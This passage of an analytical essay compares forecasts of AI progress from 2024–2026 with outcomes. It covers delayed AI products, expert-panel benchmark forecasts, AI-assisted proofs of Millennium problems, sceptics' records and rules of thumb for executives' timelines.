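Apple seems to have changed more than it had planned. In June 2025, Federighi told Ulanoff that the second design was not a fresh start. A year later, Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri, said that Apple had rebuilt it from scratch (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Apple also used Google's Gemini models to train the new system, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026).

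### Five other products

The delays to other products had different causes:

| Product | Announced | Promised date | Actual release | Delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's personalised Siri | June 2024 | By June 2025 | September 2026 | 15 months | Unreliable model |
| Amazon's rebuilt Alexa | September 2023 | "Soon" | First users in March 2025, all US customers in February 2026 | No deadline to measure from | Unreliable model |
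| Humane AI Pin | November 2023 | March 2024 | April 2024, withdrawn in February 2025 | Under a month | Weak demand |
| Rabbit r1 | January 2024 | March 2024 | April 2024, with much of its promised ability missing | About a month | Unreliable model |
| Microsoft Recall | May 2024 | 18 June 2024 | 25 April 2025 | 10 months | Security fault |
| OpenAI's Media Manager | May 2024 | "By 2025" | Apparently never | At least 23 months | Abandoned priority |

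In September 2023, Amazon demonstrated an Alexa voice assistant rebuilt around a language model and said that American customers would soon be able to try it. It reached its first users 18 months later and was not available to everyone until more than two years after the demonstration.

The old Alexa matched each request to one of a fixed set of commands, so it understood little but could reliably turn on a lamp. A language model can handle a much wider range of requests, but it might name a lamp that doesn't exist or take several seconds to respond. In January 2025, Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on advanced AI, said that invented answers had to fall almost to zero before the company could release the new Alexa. Millions of people already used Alexa for timers and lights, so Amazon could not accept mistakes on easy requests in exchange for better conversation.

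Humane, a company founded by two former Apple employees, sold a $699 computer that people pinned to their clothes and spoke to. It delivered the device only days later than planned, but reviewers found it slow, hot and often wrong. Humane had hoped to sell about 100,000 in the first year but had shipped roughly 10,000 by August 2024, and for much of that summer customers returned more pins than they bought. HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million in February 2025, and the pins stopped working ten days later.

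Rabbit also delivered its $199 handheld device, the r1, about on time. The company had said that a "large action model" would operate apps for the owner, but at launch the r1 worked with only four outside services, including Uber and Spotify. That October, Rabbit released an experimental agent for using websites more generally. The r1 sold far better than the AI Pin, so its main failure was that it fell short of what Rabbit had advertised.

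Microsoft Recall takes frequent screenshots so that users can search for anything they have seen on their computer. After Microsoft announced it, security researchers found that early versions stored the text from these screenshots in an unencrypted database, which malware could copy. Microsoft first made the feature optional, then withdrew it days before the planned release. It added encryption and an identity check before releasing Recall the following April. The delay ratio is about 12, but only because Microsoft had planned to release Recall 29 days after announcing it.

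Media Manager was meant to let artists and writers tell OpenAI which of their works it could use for training. OpenAI described "by 2025" as a goal, so this counts as a missed target. The delay ratio is at least 4 if the deadline was the start of 2025, and at least 1.6 if it was the end of that year. Former employees told the press that the tool had never been much of a priority. OpenAI had less to gain commercially from the tool than from a new model, and had already received good publicity for announcing it.

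### From one good run to a product for everyone

A demonstration is a poor guide to reliability because the company chooses the requests and can try again. Suppose an assistant gets each request right 80% of the time and the demonstration contains three requests. A clean run has a 51% chance (0.8³). If the company films five attempts, the chance that at least one is clean is:

1 − (1 − 0.51)⁵ ≈ 97%

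A demonstration can show a system's best attempt, but customers see its failures too. If each of the 37 million devices in the Siri settlement received one request a day, an 80% success rate would mean 7.4 million failures daily, and a 99% rate would mean 370,000. The gap between demonstrations and everyday use is probably wider still, because engineers can tune a system for the rehearsed requests, while a customer's phone might hold messages from four people called John and an old booking for a cancelled flight.

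Rare failures are also slow to find. By the same calculation as for driverless cars, testers need about 3,000 varied requests in a row without a failure to be reasonably sure that an assistant fails less than once in 1,000 requests. Each change to the model can outdate some of those results. A plausible error, such as a wrong arrival time, can also do more harm than a refusal.

Outsiders can judge an announced release date by how much of the product the company lets them see. Gruber ranks products by whether staff will demonstrate them live, whether reporters can try them under supervision, whether there is a public test version and whether customers can buy them. The personalised Siri had reached none of these stages when Apple announced it in 2024, and it was 15 months late. Siri AI went to developers on the day Apple announced it in 2026 and reached the public 14 weeks later. One company's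 record is a small sample, and the Rabbit r1 shows that even a product on sale can lack the ability that made people want it.

### Did the delays mean that AI progress was slow?

Two of these delays had almost nothing to do with how fast AI models were improving. Recall read screens well enough, but Microsoft had trouble with how it stored the results. Media Manager depended on whether OpenAI was willing to build it. By contrast, Meta's reported trouble with Behemoth was with the model's quality.

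Siri and Alexa provide better evidence. Apple and Amazon had plenty of money and engineers, yet both struggled to make a language model act reliably on personal requests. Federighi told Stern in June 2025 that nobody was doing this really well, which fits the poor results of OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent that year. The models of 2024 were probably not reliable enough for these products. Apple may also have lengthened its own delay by using weaker models than its competitors had, since reviewers still complained of that in 2026.

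Apple's delay of Siri features, announced in March 2025, was not a sign that AI in general was slowing. While Apple was rebuilding Siri, METR's estimate of the leading model's time horizon roughly doubled between August and November 2025.

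## Forecasts from the same years that were too cautious

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems reached scores in mathematics and programming that most forecasters had not expected for years. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. For the most part, he found, only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly.

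Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, or a delay ratio of 1 to 3. Weil's forecast for agents (about 1.7) and Amodei's for code at Anthropic (probably 2.3) fit that range. Musk's forecast of robotaxis for half the American population is outside it, at 3.1 and rising, though Todd was writing about AI companies rather than carmakers.

Todd chose which forecasts to review and graded his own. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that AI progressed faster than expected supports his earlier argument. Still, he grades himself strictly, counting three of his five formal forecasts as within the range he gave and two as misses that were much too slow. He also credits most forecasters, himself included, with correctly expecting no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

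### The LEAP panel

Todd's formal forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations answer new questions every month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

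| Question | Median forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) by the end of 2026 | Experts 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

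The outcome figures for the two benchmarks come from Todd. The experts' programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The FrontierMath forecasts for 2030 have already proved too cautious, because a record score cannot fall. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's launch post, 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues define saturation as a score of at least 90%. Todd was more bullish than most, but in August 2025 he still forecast a score of only 32% by the end of 2026. Models had passed that score by December 2025, so the delay ratio is at most about 0.3.

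Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which might inflate OpenAI's scores. This concern matters less now that AI has begun solving problems nobody had the answer to.

The time-horizon forecast is a weaker example of excessive caution than Todd suggests. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI got there in April. Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The published record was 1.5 hours until 8 May, when METR added a score of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April. That score was above the public's median forecast, but 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

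Even so, both groups were probably too cautious. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, and Mythos accounted for most of that rise before the survey closed. Todd's forecast was six hours, and in October he thought it was on track.

Another apparent underprediction comes mostly from a bad starting figure. Todd says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. But the institute had told panellists that the share was about 2% in late 2024, using an early version of a paper whose later version implies 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, AI use grew 1.4-fold from that corrected starting point, less than the doubling the panellists had expected.

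People also cite LEAP's question about three scenarios for 2030 as evidence of experts' caution. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI can outperform any freelance software engineer and write prize-worthy novels. But titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had asked a different question, which was what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert could answer 23% because they were certain that this share of the panel would choose "rapid", or because they thought it was only the most likely share. The answers therefore don't show how probable experts thought rapid progress was, and the institute corrected its wording.

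AI may have caught up with superforecasters sooner than they expected. In an earlier LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, which uses questions about future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably drawn level. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions settled so far favour short-term topics with plenty of data, where AI has an advantage. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The forecast also remains open, because it was that AI would beat superforecasters, not just match them.

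### Revenue in 2026

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also underestimated 2025 revenue, expecting about half of what the companies reported.

Part of the 2026 total depends on how sales through partners are counted. In September, the press widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the true figure was $20 billion lower, because the $70 billion included those sales in full, as Anthropic's figures do. If Todd's July count also included them in full for OpenAI, the two companies may not have passed $90 billion that month.

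Anthropic and OpenAI together had almost certainly passed it by the end of September. Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion that month, and OpenAI's corrected $50 billion brings the total to $115 billion. If a stricter count cut Anthropic's revenue by the same share as OpenAI's, the total would still be about $96 billion.

The *AI 2027* scenario was also too cautious about revenue. It forecast $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, and Anthropic exceeded that on either count. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which looks far too high with less than a month left.

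### AI and the famous open problems

The largest underprediction of the period was in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved one by 2024.

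AI's results in math in 2025 gave little sign of the progress that followed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23, matched them on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work.

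LEAP's panellists forecast the Millennium problems between August and September 2025. Their answers appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), and those of one superforecaster, Dan Mayland, in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*:

| Forecaster | When AI would solve a famous problem, or help substantially |
|---|---|
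| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, January 2025 | Within a year or a year and a half |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Mayland | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by the end of 2027 |

The results then came quickly. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July, AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own, and gives the unit distance problem as an example. This problem concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

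In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, by proving that the equations can break down. Mathematicians had sometimes made model fluids behave strangely by adding contrived outside forces, but Quanta Magazine explains that the prize problem allows only smooth forces. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from. OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute is over who deserves credit, so it affects whether this counts as a solution by AI, but a second Millennium problem was solved two months later.

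The Riemann hypothesis says that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that, as a useful by-product, Claude raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

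By October, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis.

Their proof is a library of about 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). It is written for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so nobody has to read all the code to know that the proof is correct. The two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026)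 quotes their announcement, in which they express "full confidence" in it.

### How wrong the mathematics forecasts were

The AI researchers' median allowed more than 29 years. The Navier-Stokes proof took 21 months and the Riemann proof 23, so the delay ratio is about 0.06. A median of 2054 does leave room for an earlier date, however. If the researchers thought a solution equally likely in every year until it came, then with a median wait of *m* years:

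chance of a solution within *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a median wait of 29.5 years implies about a 5% chance of one within two years. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but the researchers probably gave this one even less, since most people who expect a breakthrough in the 2050s don't think it is just as likely next year.

Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof makes grading harder. He guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict reader could say that a person and an AI solved the problem together, which is not quite what the researchers were forecasting. Under LEAP's question, though, substantial help from AI counts if most of a panel of five specialists agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably needed it.

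LEAP's question depends on a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require a solution to have been published for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. Mayland noticed this and put the chance for 2027 at almost zero. If he read the rules correctly, the question for 2027 will resolve to "no", even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Todd's 7% forecast, which he calls "woefully off", would then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.005.

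The experts' low numbers for 2027 and 2030 are therefore weak evidence of what they thought AI could do. Their 60% for 2040 is better evidence, because a two-year wait makes little difference over 15 years. It still looks too cautious, since the event happened about a year after the forecast.

Hassabis came closest. Press reports had identified Navier-Stokes as the problem he meant. His 18-month forecast period ended in July 2026, and the proof arrived about two months later, for a delay ratio of about 1.1. But he was describing his own company's work with a team of mathematicians, and OpenAI produced the proof instead.

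Panellists who gave low probabilities mostly argued from history and from the nature of the task. Only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved in 25 years, but that record described only human mathematicians. Olympiad questions have known solutions that a gifted student can find in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Some panellists thought that language models could never supply the necessary ideas and that AI would need an entirely new design. Claude, which is a language model, proved them wrong. Todd had also expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

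### Sceptics who expected too little

In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems. The remark had no deadline, so it can't be strictly graded, but OpenAI's proof came 15 months later. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed. Todd reports that Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

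Other sceptics, including the widely cited writer and podcaster Ed Zitron, doubted the business rather than the technology. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by the programmer Dan Luu, compares Zitron's claims with later events. Luu discloses that he owns index funds and some early-stage investments but has no particular stake in AI companies. His detailed example is a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow.

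Luu checked this against the companies' accounts:

| Growth on a year earlier | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, revenue | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Meta, operating profit | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| Alphabet, revenue | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Alphabet, operating profit | 33% | 15% | 30% |
| Microsoft, revenue | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Microsoft, operating profit | 17% | 21% | 19% |

"Dying" sets no deadline, and Luu concedes that one could say Meta just hasn't died yet. But the claim that these companies did not know how to grow was about the present, and their accounts contradict it. Only Meta's profits, which have grown more slowly each year, give Zitron any support.

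Luu also examines Zitron's reasoning, since a forecast's outcome doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was good. Zitron relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, while Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. He also blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine. Luu, who once worked at Google, answers that even if this were true, Google could still grow through YouTube and its cloud business.

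Luu picked Zitron because people cite him so often, so Zitron's record can't represent sceptics in general. Revenue at three large companies tests his business claims, not what AI can do. Meta and Alphabet earn most of their money from advertising and could have grown as fast with mediocre AI.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Todd attributes some of his caution to how he read benchmark scores. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points expects a rise from 2% to 4% to be followed by a gain of about two more points.

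A score often moves more steadily if one converts it to log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 20% means odds of 0.25. For a score *p*:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A simple model illustrates the reason. In it, the log-odds of solving a problem equal the system's ability minus the problem's difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every month, so do the log-odds. The percentage of problems solved barely moves while nearly every problem is too hard, then climbs fast, and levels off when only the hardest problems remain.

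Suppose that a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in two months. The odds have roughly doubled, from 0.020 to 0.042. The two ways of extending the trend soon give very different forecasts:

| Month | Adding two points every two months | Multiplying the odds by 2.04 every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | 8% | 15% |
| 10 | 12% | 42% |
| 14 | 16% | 75% |

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, and was 94% in September 2026. Nine more months of gains at the earlier rate, 38.7 points in about a year, would have brought it to only about 70%. The odds of a correct answer rose 34-fold over that first year, from 0.020 to 0.69. Nine more months at that pace would have multiplied the odds by about 14, to 9.6, which is a score of 91%.

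Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and small errors in a low score can change the result a lot. If the first score had been 4% instead of 2%, the log-odds forecast would have been 85%. The method can also overshoot, for example on a benchmark where one problem in ten is faulty and scores may stall near 90% however capable the models become.

Many of the experts must also have expected progress on FrontierMath to slow down, because the choice of scale does not explain all of their caution. By the summer of 2025, Epoch AI had measured scores of up to 18.7% for OpenAI's o3. Even a straight line in percentage points from 2% in late 2024 would have passed 75% before 2029, but LEAP's median expert expected 75% only by the end of 2030. Todd describes doing something similar in early 2025. He could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast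 about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress stayed on the new one.

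## What the misses have in common, and whether underprediction has ended

The table below groups 30 forecasts by whether they concerned AI's abilities, the release of a product, its use, or physical machines. A delay ratio above 1 means the event came late.

| Kind | Forecaster | Forecast | Error | Delay ratio | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Musk | AI smarter than any one person around the end of 2025 | Over | At least 1.5 | No |
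| Capability | Zuckerberg | AI as good as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Over | 1.4 | Probably |
| Capability | Hassabis | AI solves a famous mathematics problem within 18 months | Over | 1.1 | Yes |
| Capability | OpenAI | AI research intern by September 2026 | None | 0.9 | Yes, by its own definition |
| Capability | AI Digest respondents | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | Over | 1.3 | Yes |
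| Capability | *AI 2027* | Various measures for 2025 | Over | About 1.5 | In part |
| Capability | LEAP experts | 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | Under | About 0.2 or less | Yes |
| Capability | AI researchers | AI solves a famous mathematics problem by about 2054 | Under | 0.06 | Yes |
| Capability | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of mathematics olympiad gold by July 2025 | Under | No date given | Yes |
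| Release | Metaculus and Manifold | GPT-5 between September 2024 and February 2025 | Over | 1.5 to 2.2 | Yes |
| Release | Metaculus | GPT-6 in May 2027 | Under | 0.6 or less | Yes |
| Release | Manifold | Open OpenAI model in May 2025 | Over | 2 to 3 | Yes |
| Release | Musk | Grok 5 by the end of 2025 | Over | At least 1.6 | Not by March 2026 |
| Release | Apple | Personalised Siri by June 2025 | Over | 2.3 | Yes |
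| Release | Microsoft | Recall within 29 days | Over | About 12 | Yes |
| Release | OpenAI | Media Manager "by 2025" (a goal) | Over | At least 1.6 | Apparently not |
| Deployment | Weil | ChatGPT runs errands in 2025 | Over | 1.7 | Yes |
| Deployment | Altman | Agents join the workforce in 2025, beyond programming | Over | At least 1.9 | No |
| Deployment | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code within six months (at Anthropic) | Over | Probably 2.3 | Probably |
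| Deployment | Benioff | A billion agents by the end of 2025 (a goal) | Over | Not measured | No |
| Deployment | Gartner | Search volume down 25% by 2026 | Over | At least 1.5 | No |
| Deployment | Gartner | Over 80% of enterprises use generative AI by 2026 | None, read loosely | Not measured | Probably |
| Deployment | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion combined AI revenue at the end of 2025 | Under | Below 1 | Yes |
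| Deployment | Superforecasters | $90 billion combined AI revenue at the end of 2026 | Under | Below 1 | Yes |
| Machine | Musk | Several thousand useful Optimus robots by the end of 2025 | Over | At least 2 | No |
| Machine | Musk | Tesla taxis without monitors in Austin by June 2025 | Over | 2.4 | Yes |
| Machine | Musk | Tesla taxis for half the US population by the end of 2025 (a goal) | Over | At least 3.1 | No |
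| Machine | Musk | Tesla taxis in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | Over | 5.5 | Yes |
| Machine | Waymo | 100,000 rides a week by summer 2024 | None | About 1 | Yes |
| Machine | Vogt | Federal approval of Cruise's Origin within days | Over | None | Never will |

Eleven of the 21 overpredictions have since come true, or probably have. Their median delay ratio is just over 2, and none was more than 15 months late. The cases that have not come true may turn out much worse.

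The direction of the error depended heavily on who was forecasting. The next table leaves out *AI 2027* and Gartner, which were neither selling AI nor polling a crowd:

| Forecasters | Kind | Too aggressive | Too cautious | About right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and companies | Capability | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| | Release | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Deployment | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Machine | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Panels, markets and surveys | Capability | 1 | 3 | 0 |
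| | Release | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | Deployment | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All 16 of the misses by executives and companies were too aggressive. Musk made six of them, but the pattern holds without him. Of the nine misses by panels, markets and surveys, six were too cautious, and two of the three overpredictions were about release dates. These are well-known forecasts rather than a random sample, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often either group is wrong.

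### Have expectations passed reality?

One answer is that people used to expect too little of AI and now expect too much. At the start of 2026, Newport wrote that he was done reacting to predictions and wanted people to respond to what AI could already do. Marcus (2026) argued in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk's August 2026 forecast of superhuman AI for everything digital by the end of 2027 repeated his 2024 forecast with a later date. Marcus also blamed journalists for printing such forecasts without checking the speaker's record. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Andrej Karpathy thinks the need to raise money has pushed AI leaders into making unrealistic promises.

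The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which people still regard as tools even though they changed the world. On this view, AI can keep reaching technical milestones while forecasts about their consequences keep failing.

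Programming is the best example of how a forecast can be right about a task but wrong about what follows. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that people had expected software engineers to become obsolete, and output to explode, once AI wrote nearly all the code. He said AI now writes about 100% of the code on many teams, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. His explanation is that delegating a task to AI is not the same as automating it, that automating every task does not automate the whole process, and that even an automated process may not bring faster progress.

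This fits the executives' record well. Amodei's forecast probably came true eight months late if it is read as a forecast about Anthropic's lines of code, but the average software firm that adopted agents showed no measurable rise in completed projects.

It does not fit the panels, whose forecasts of mathematics were too cautious by years or decades. Marcus wrote on 2 September that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten challenges he had set for it in 2024. By the end of November AI had solved one Millennium Prize Problem and helped a mathematician at Anthropic solve another, which surely meets his standard for a Nobel-worthy discovery. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical of imminent superintelligence but concedes that the record on capabilities favours those who expected rapid progress. He thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute the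 speed and scale of change, not its direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on disappointing products either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that GPT-5's reception had increased interest in their essay, because one product update should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said their theory holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, makes the future unlike the past. METR's findings at Anthropic therefore matter more to the theory than a late product does.

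### Are the misses noise around continued underprediction?

Todd, by contrast, thinks almost everyone expected too little in these years. The best evidence is the size of the errors. The AI researchers' median date for a famous mathematics problem was about 28 years too late, while every overprediction that has come true did so within 15 months of its forecast date. The errors are also lopsided when measured as ratios. A delay ratio of 0.06 means the forecast allowed about 17 times as long as the event took, whereas a typical late event took about twice as long as forecast.

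Todd's main argument from March 2025 has also held up so far. He expected four things to keep improving AI through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing power while a model answers, and better software around the models.

Part of the imbalance is unavoidable, though, because a forecast for 2054 can turn out to be decades too late, while a forecast for 2025 can so far have missed by only about a year. The AI researchers' error is still very large after allowing for this, since what they expected to take 29 years took two.

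But the overpredictions are systematic, because the executives all erred in the same direction, while random errors would have fallen on both sides. Todd acknowledges that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His account is convincing for panels' forecasts of capabilities and revenue.

Some of Todd's own forecasts may not have been too cautious either. He says he had fixed his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. He thinks his forecast of the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 might prove too high, though still within the range he gave.

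### Does the direction depend on what people forecast?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave a third answer. He described himself as moderately bearish in the short term and explosively bullish in the long term. He wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict.

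Patel (2025) described spending perhaps more than a hundred hours building small AI tools for tasks on his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and the experience led him to expect AGI later than he had before.

The deployment forecasts mostly support his view. Apart from those about revenue, all of them were too aggressive except Gartner's forecast about enterprises, which was right only on a loose reading. People with nothing to sell made the same mistake. McKinsey's respondents expected more job cuts than occurred, and the AI Digest crowd expected more public concern than there was. Of the five settled forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger, only the one about the mathematics olympiad gold medal was right, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on that outcome. Three of the four misses were about work.

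Forecasts of use are not always too aggressive. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz said it was too early to call 2025 the year of the agent and suggested that 2026 might be, because people would start using agents for various tasks. That is roughly what happened with Muse and Dots.

The "impressive" half of Patel's remark fits the record less well, because five of the nine capability forecasts were too aggressive. Musk's is unmet, but the other four have delay ratios of 1.5 or less, so progress came fairly close to the short schedule. In mathematics, progress was far ahead of what the panels expected.

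Revenue is the main exception. Epoch AI thinks its survey results largely support Patel, but notes that, judging by revenue, AI seems to have become useful faster than either camp predicted. This objection is serious because customers do not usually pay for something they find useless.

Separating how many firms use AI from how much each one spends may reconcile the two. Between November 2025 and early autumn 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose by about 40%, while the leading AI companies' revenue more than tripled. If American firms were typical customers, average spending per firm would have more than doubled. This estimate is rough because consumers and foreign firms also pay for AI. Still, it suggests that a minority of customers found AI very useful while most firms had barely started using it.

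Programmers make up much of that minority. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2026 that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", with Claude Code alone bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. Patel would have been more accurate to say that AI became useful early in programming and late in most other work.

### Six months or eighteen?

Todd's rule of thumb was that when a company leader says six months, it will take six to 18, which is a delay ratio between 1 and 3. Five forecasts by leaders of AI companies have come true, or probably have: Zuckerberg's (1.4), Hassabis's (1.1), Weil's (1.7), Amodei's (probably 2.3) and OpenAI's for its research intern (0.9). The first four are inside the range, and OpenAI's came true slightly early. Musk's AGI forecast will also be inside the range if it comes true by the middle of 2029, as will Altman's forecast about agents if it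 comes true by January 2028.

The rule fails in four situations:

- **Very short deadlines.** Microsoft took about 12 times as long as planned to release Recall, because it had allowed only 29 days.
- **Fleets of machines.** Tesla's taxis reached eight metropolitan areas after 5.5 times the forecast period, and the ratio for half the population is above 3 and rising.
- **Products that the company doesn't make a priority.** If "by 2025" meant the start of that year, Media Manager's ratio is at least 4.
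- **Whole jobs.** If Amodei's forecast about code is read as a forecast about engineers' work, its ratio is at least 3.5.

Microsoft's case points to a weakness in any rule based on multiplication, because the time needed to fix a security fault doesn't depend on the original deadline.

The four late forecasts by AI company leaders missed by about two, five, eight and eight months. "Up to eight months late" therefore describes them as well as "up to three times as long" does. All four allowed 18 months or less, so they can't show which rule is better for longer forecasts, where the two differ greatly:

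| Open forecast | Deadline | Latest date at three times as long | Latest date at eight months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most or all software engineering | January 2027 | January 2029 | September 2027 |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" | March 2027 | Mid-2031 | November 2027 |
| Musk, August 2026: AI superhuman at anything digital | December 2027 | August 2030 | August 2028 |
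| OpenAI, October 2025: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | January 2033 | November 2028 |

Neither column is a forecast. Todd derived his rule by looking back at 18 months of results, the eight-month version is based on just four cases, and some of the predicted systems may not arrive by either date. But when applied to a claim about 2028, Todd's rule allows for a delay of almost five years.

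### A change in forecasters or a change in AI

Failed predictions could be appearing in the news more often just because executives now make more of the predictions people hear, not because AI has slowed or forecasters have become more optimistic.

Suppose that panels are too cautious two-thirds of the time and executives never are, roughly as in the table. If panels make 90% of the forecasts one year and executives the rest, 60% of all forecasts will be too cautious. If panels make only half of them a few years later, the figure falls to 33%, even though neither group has changed how it forecasts and AI has advanced just as fast.

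The mix of people making public forecasts probably changed after ChatGPT's release, when company heads began giving dates to large audiences. Executives' overpredictions therefore don't show that underprediction has ended. Testing that requires following the same kind of forecaster over time.

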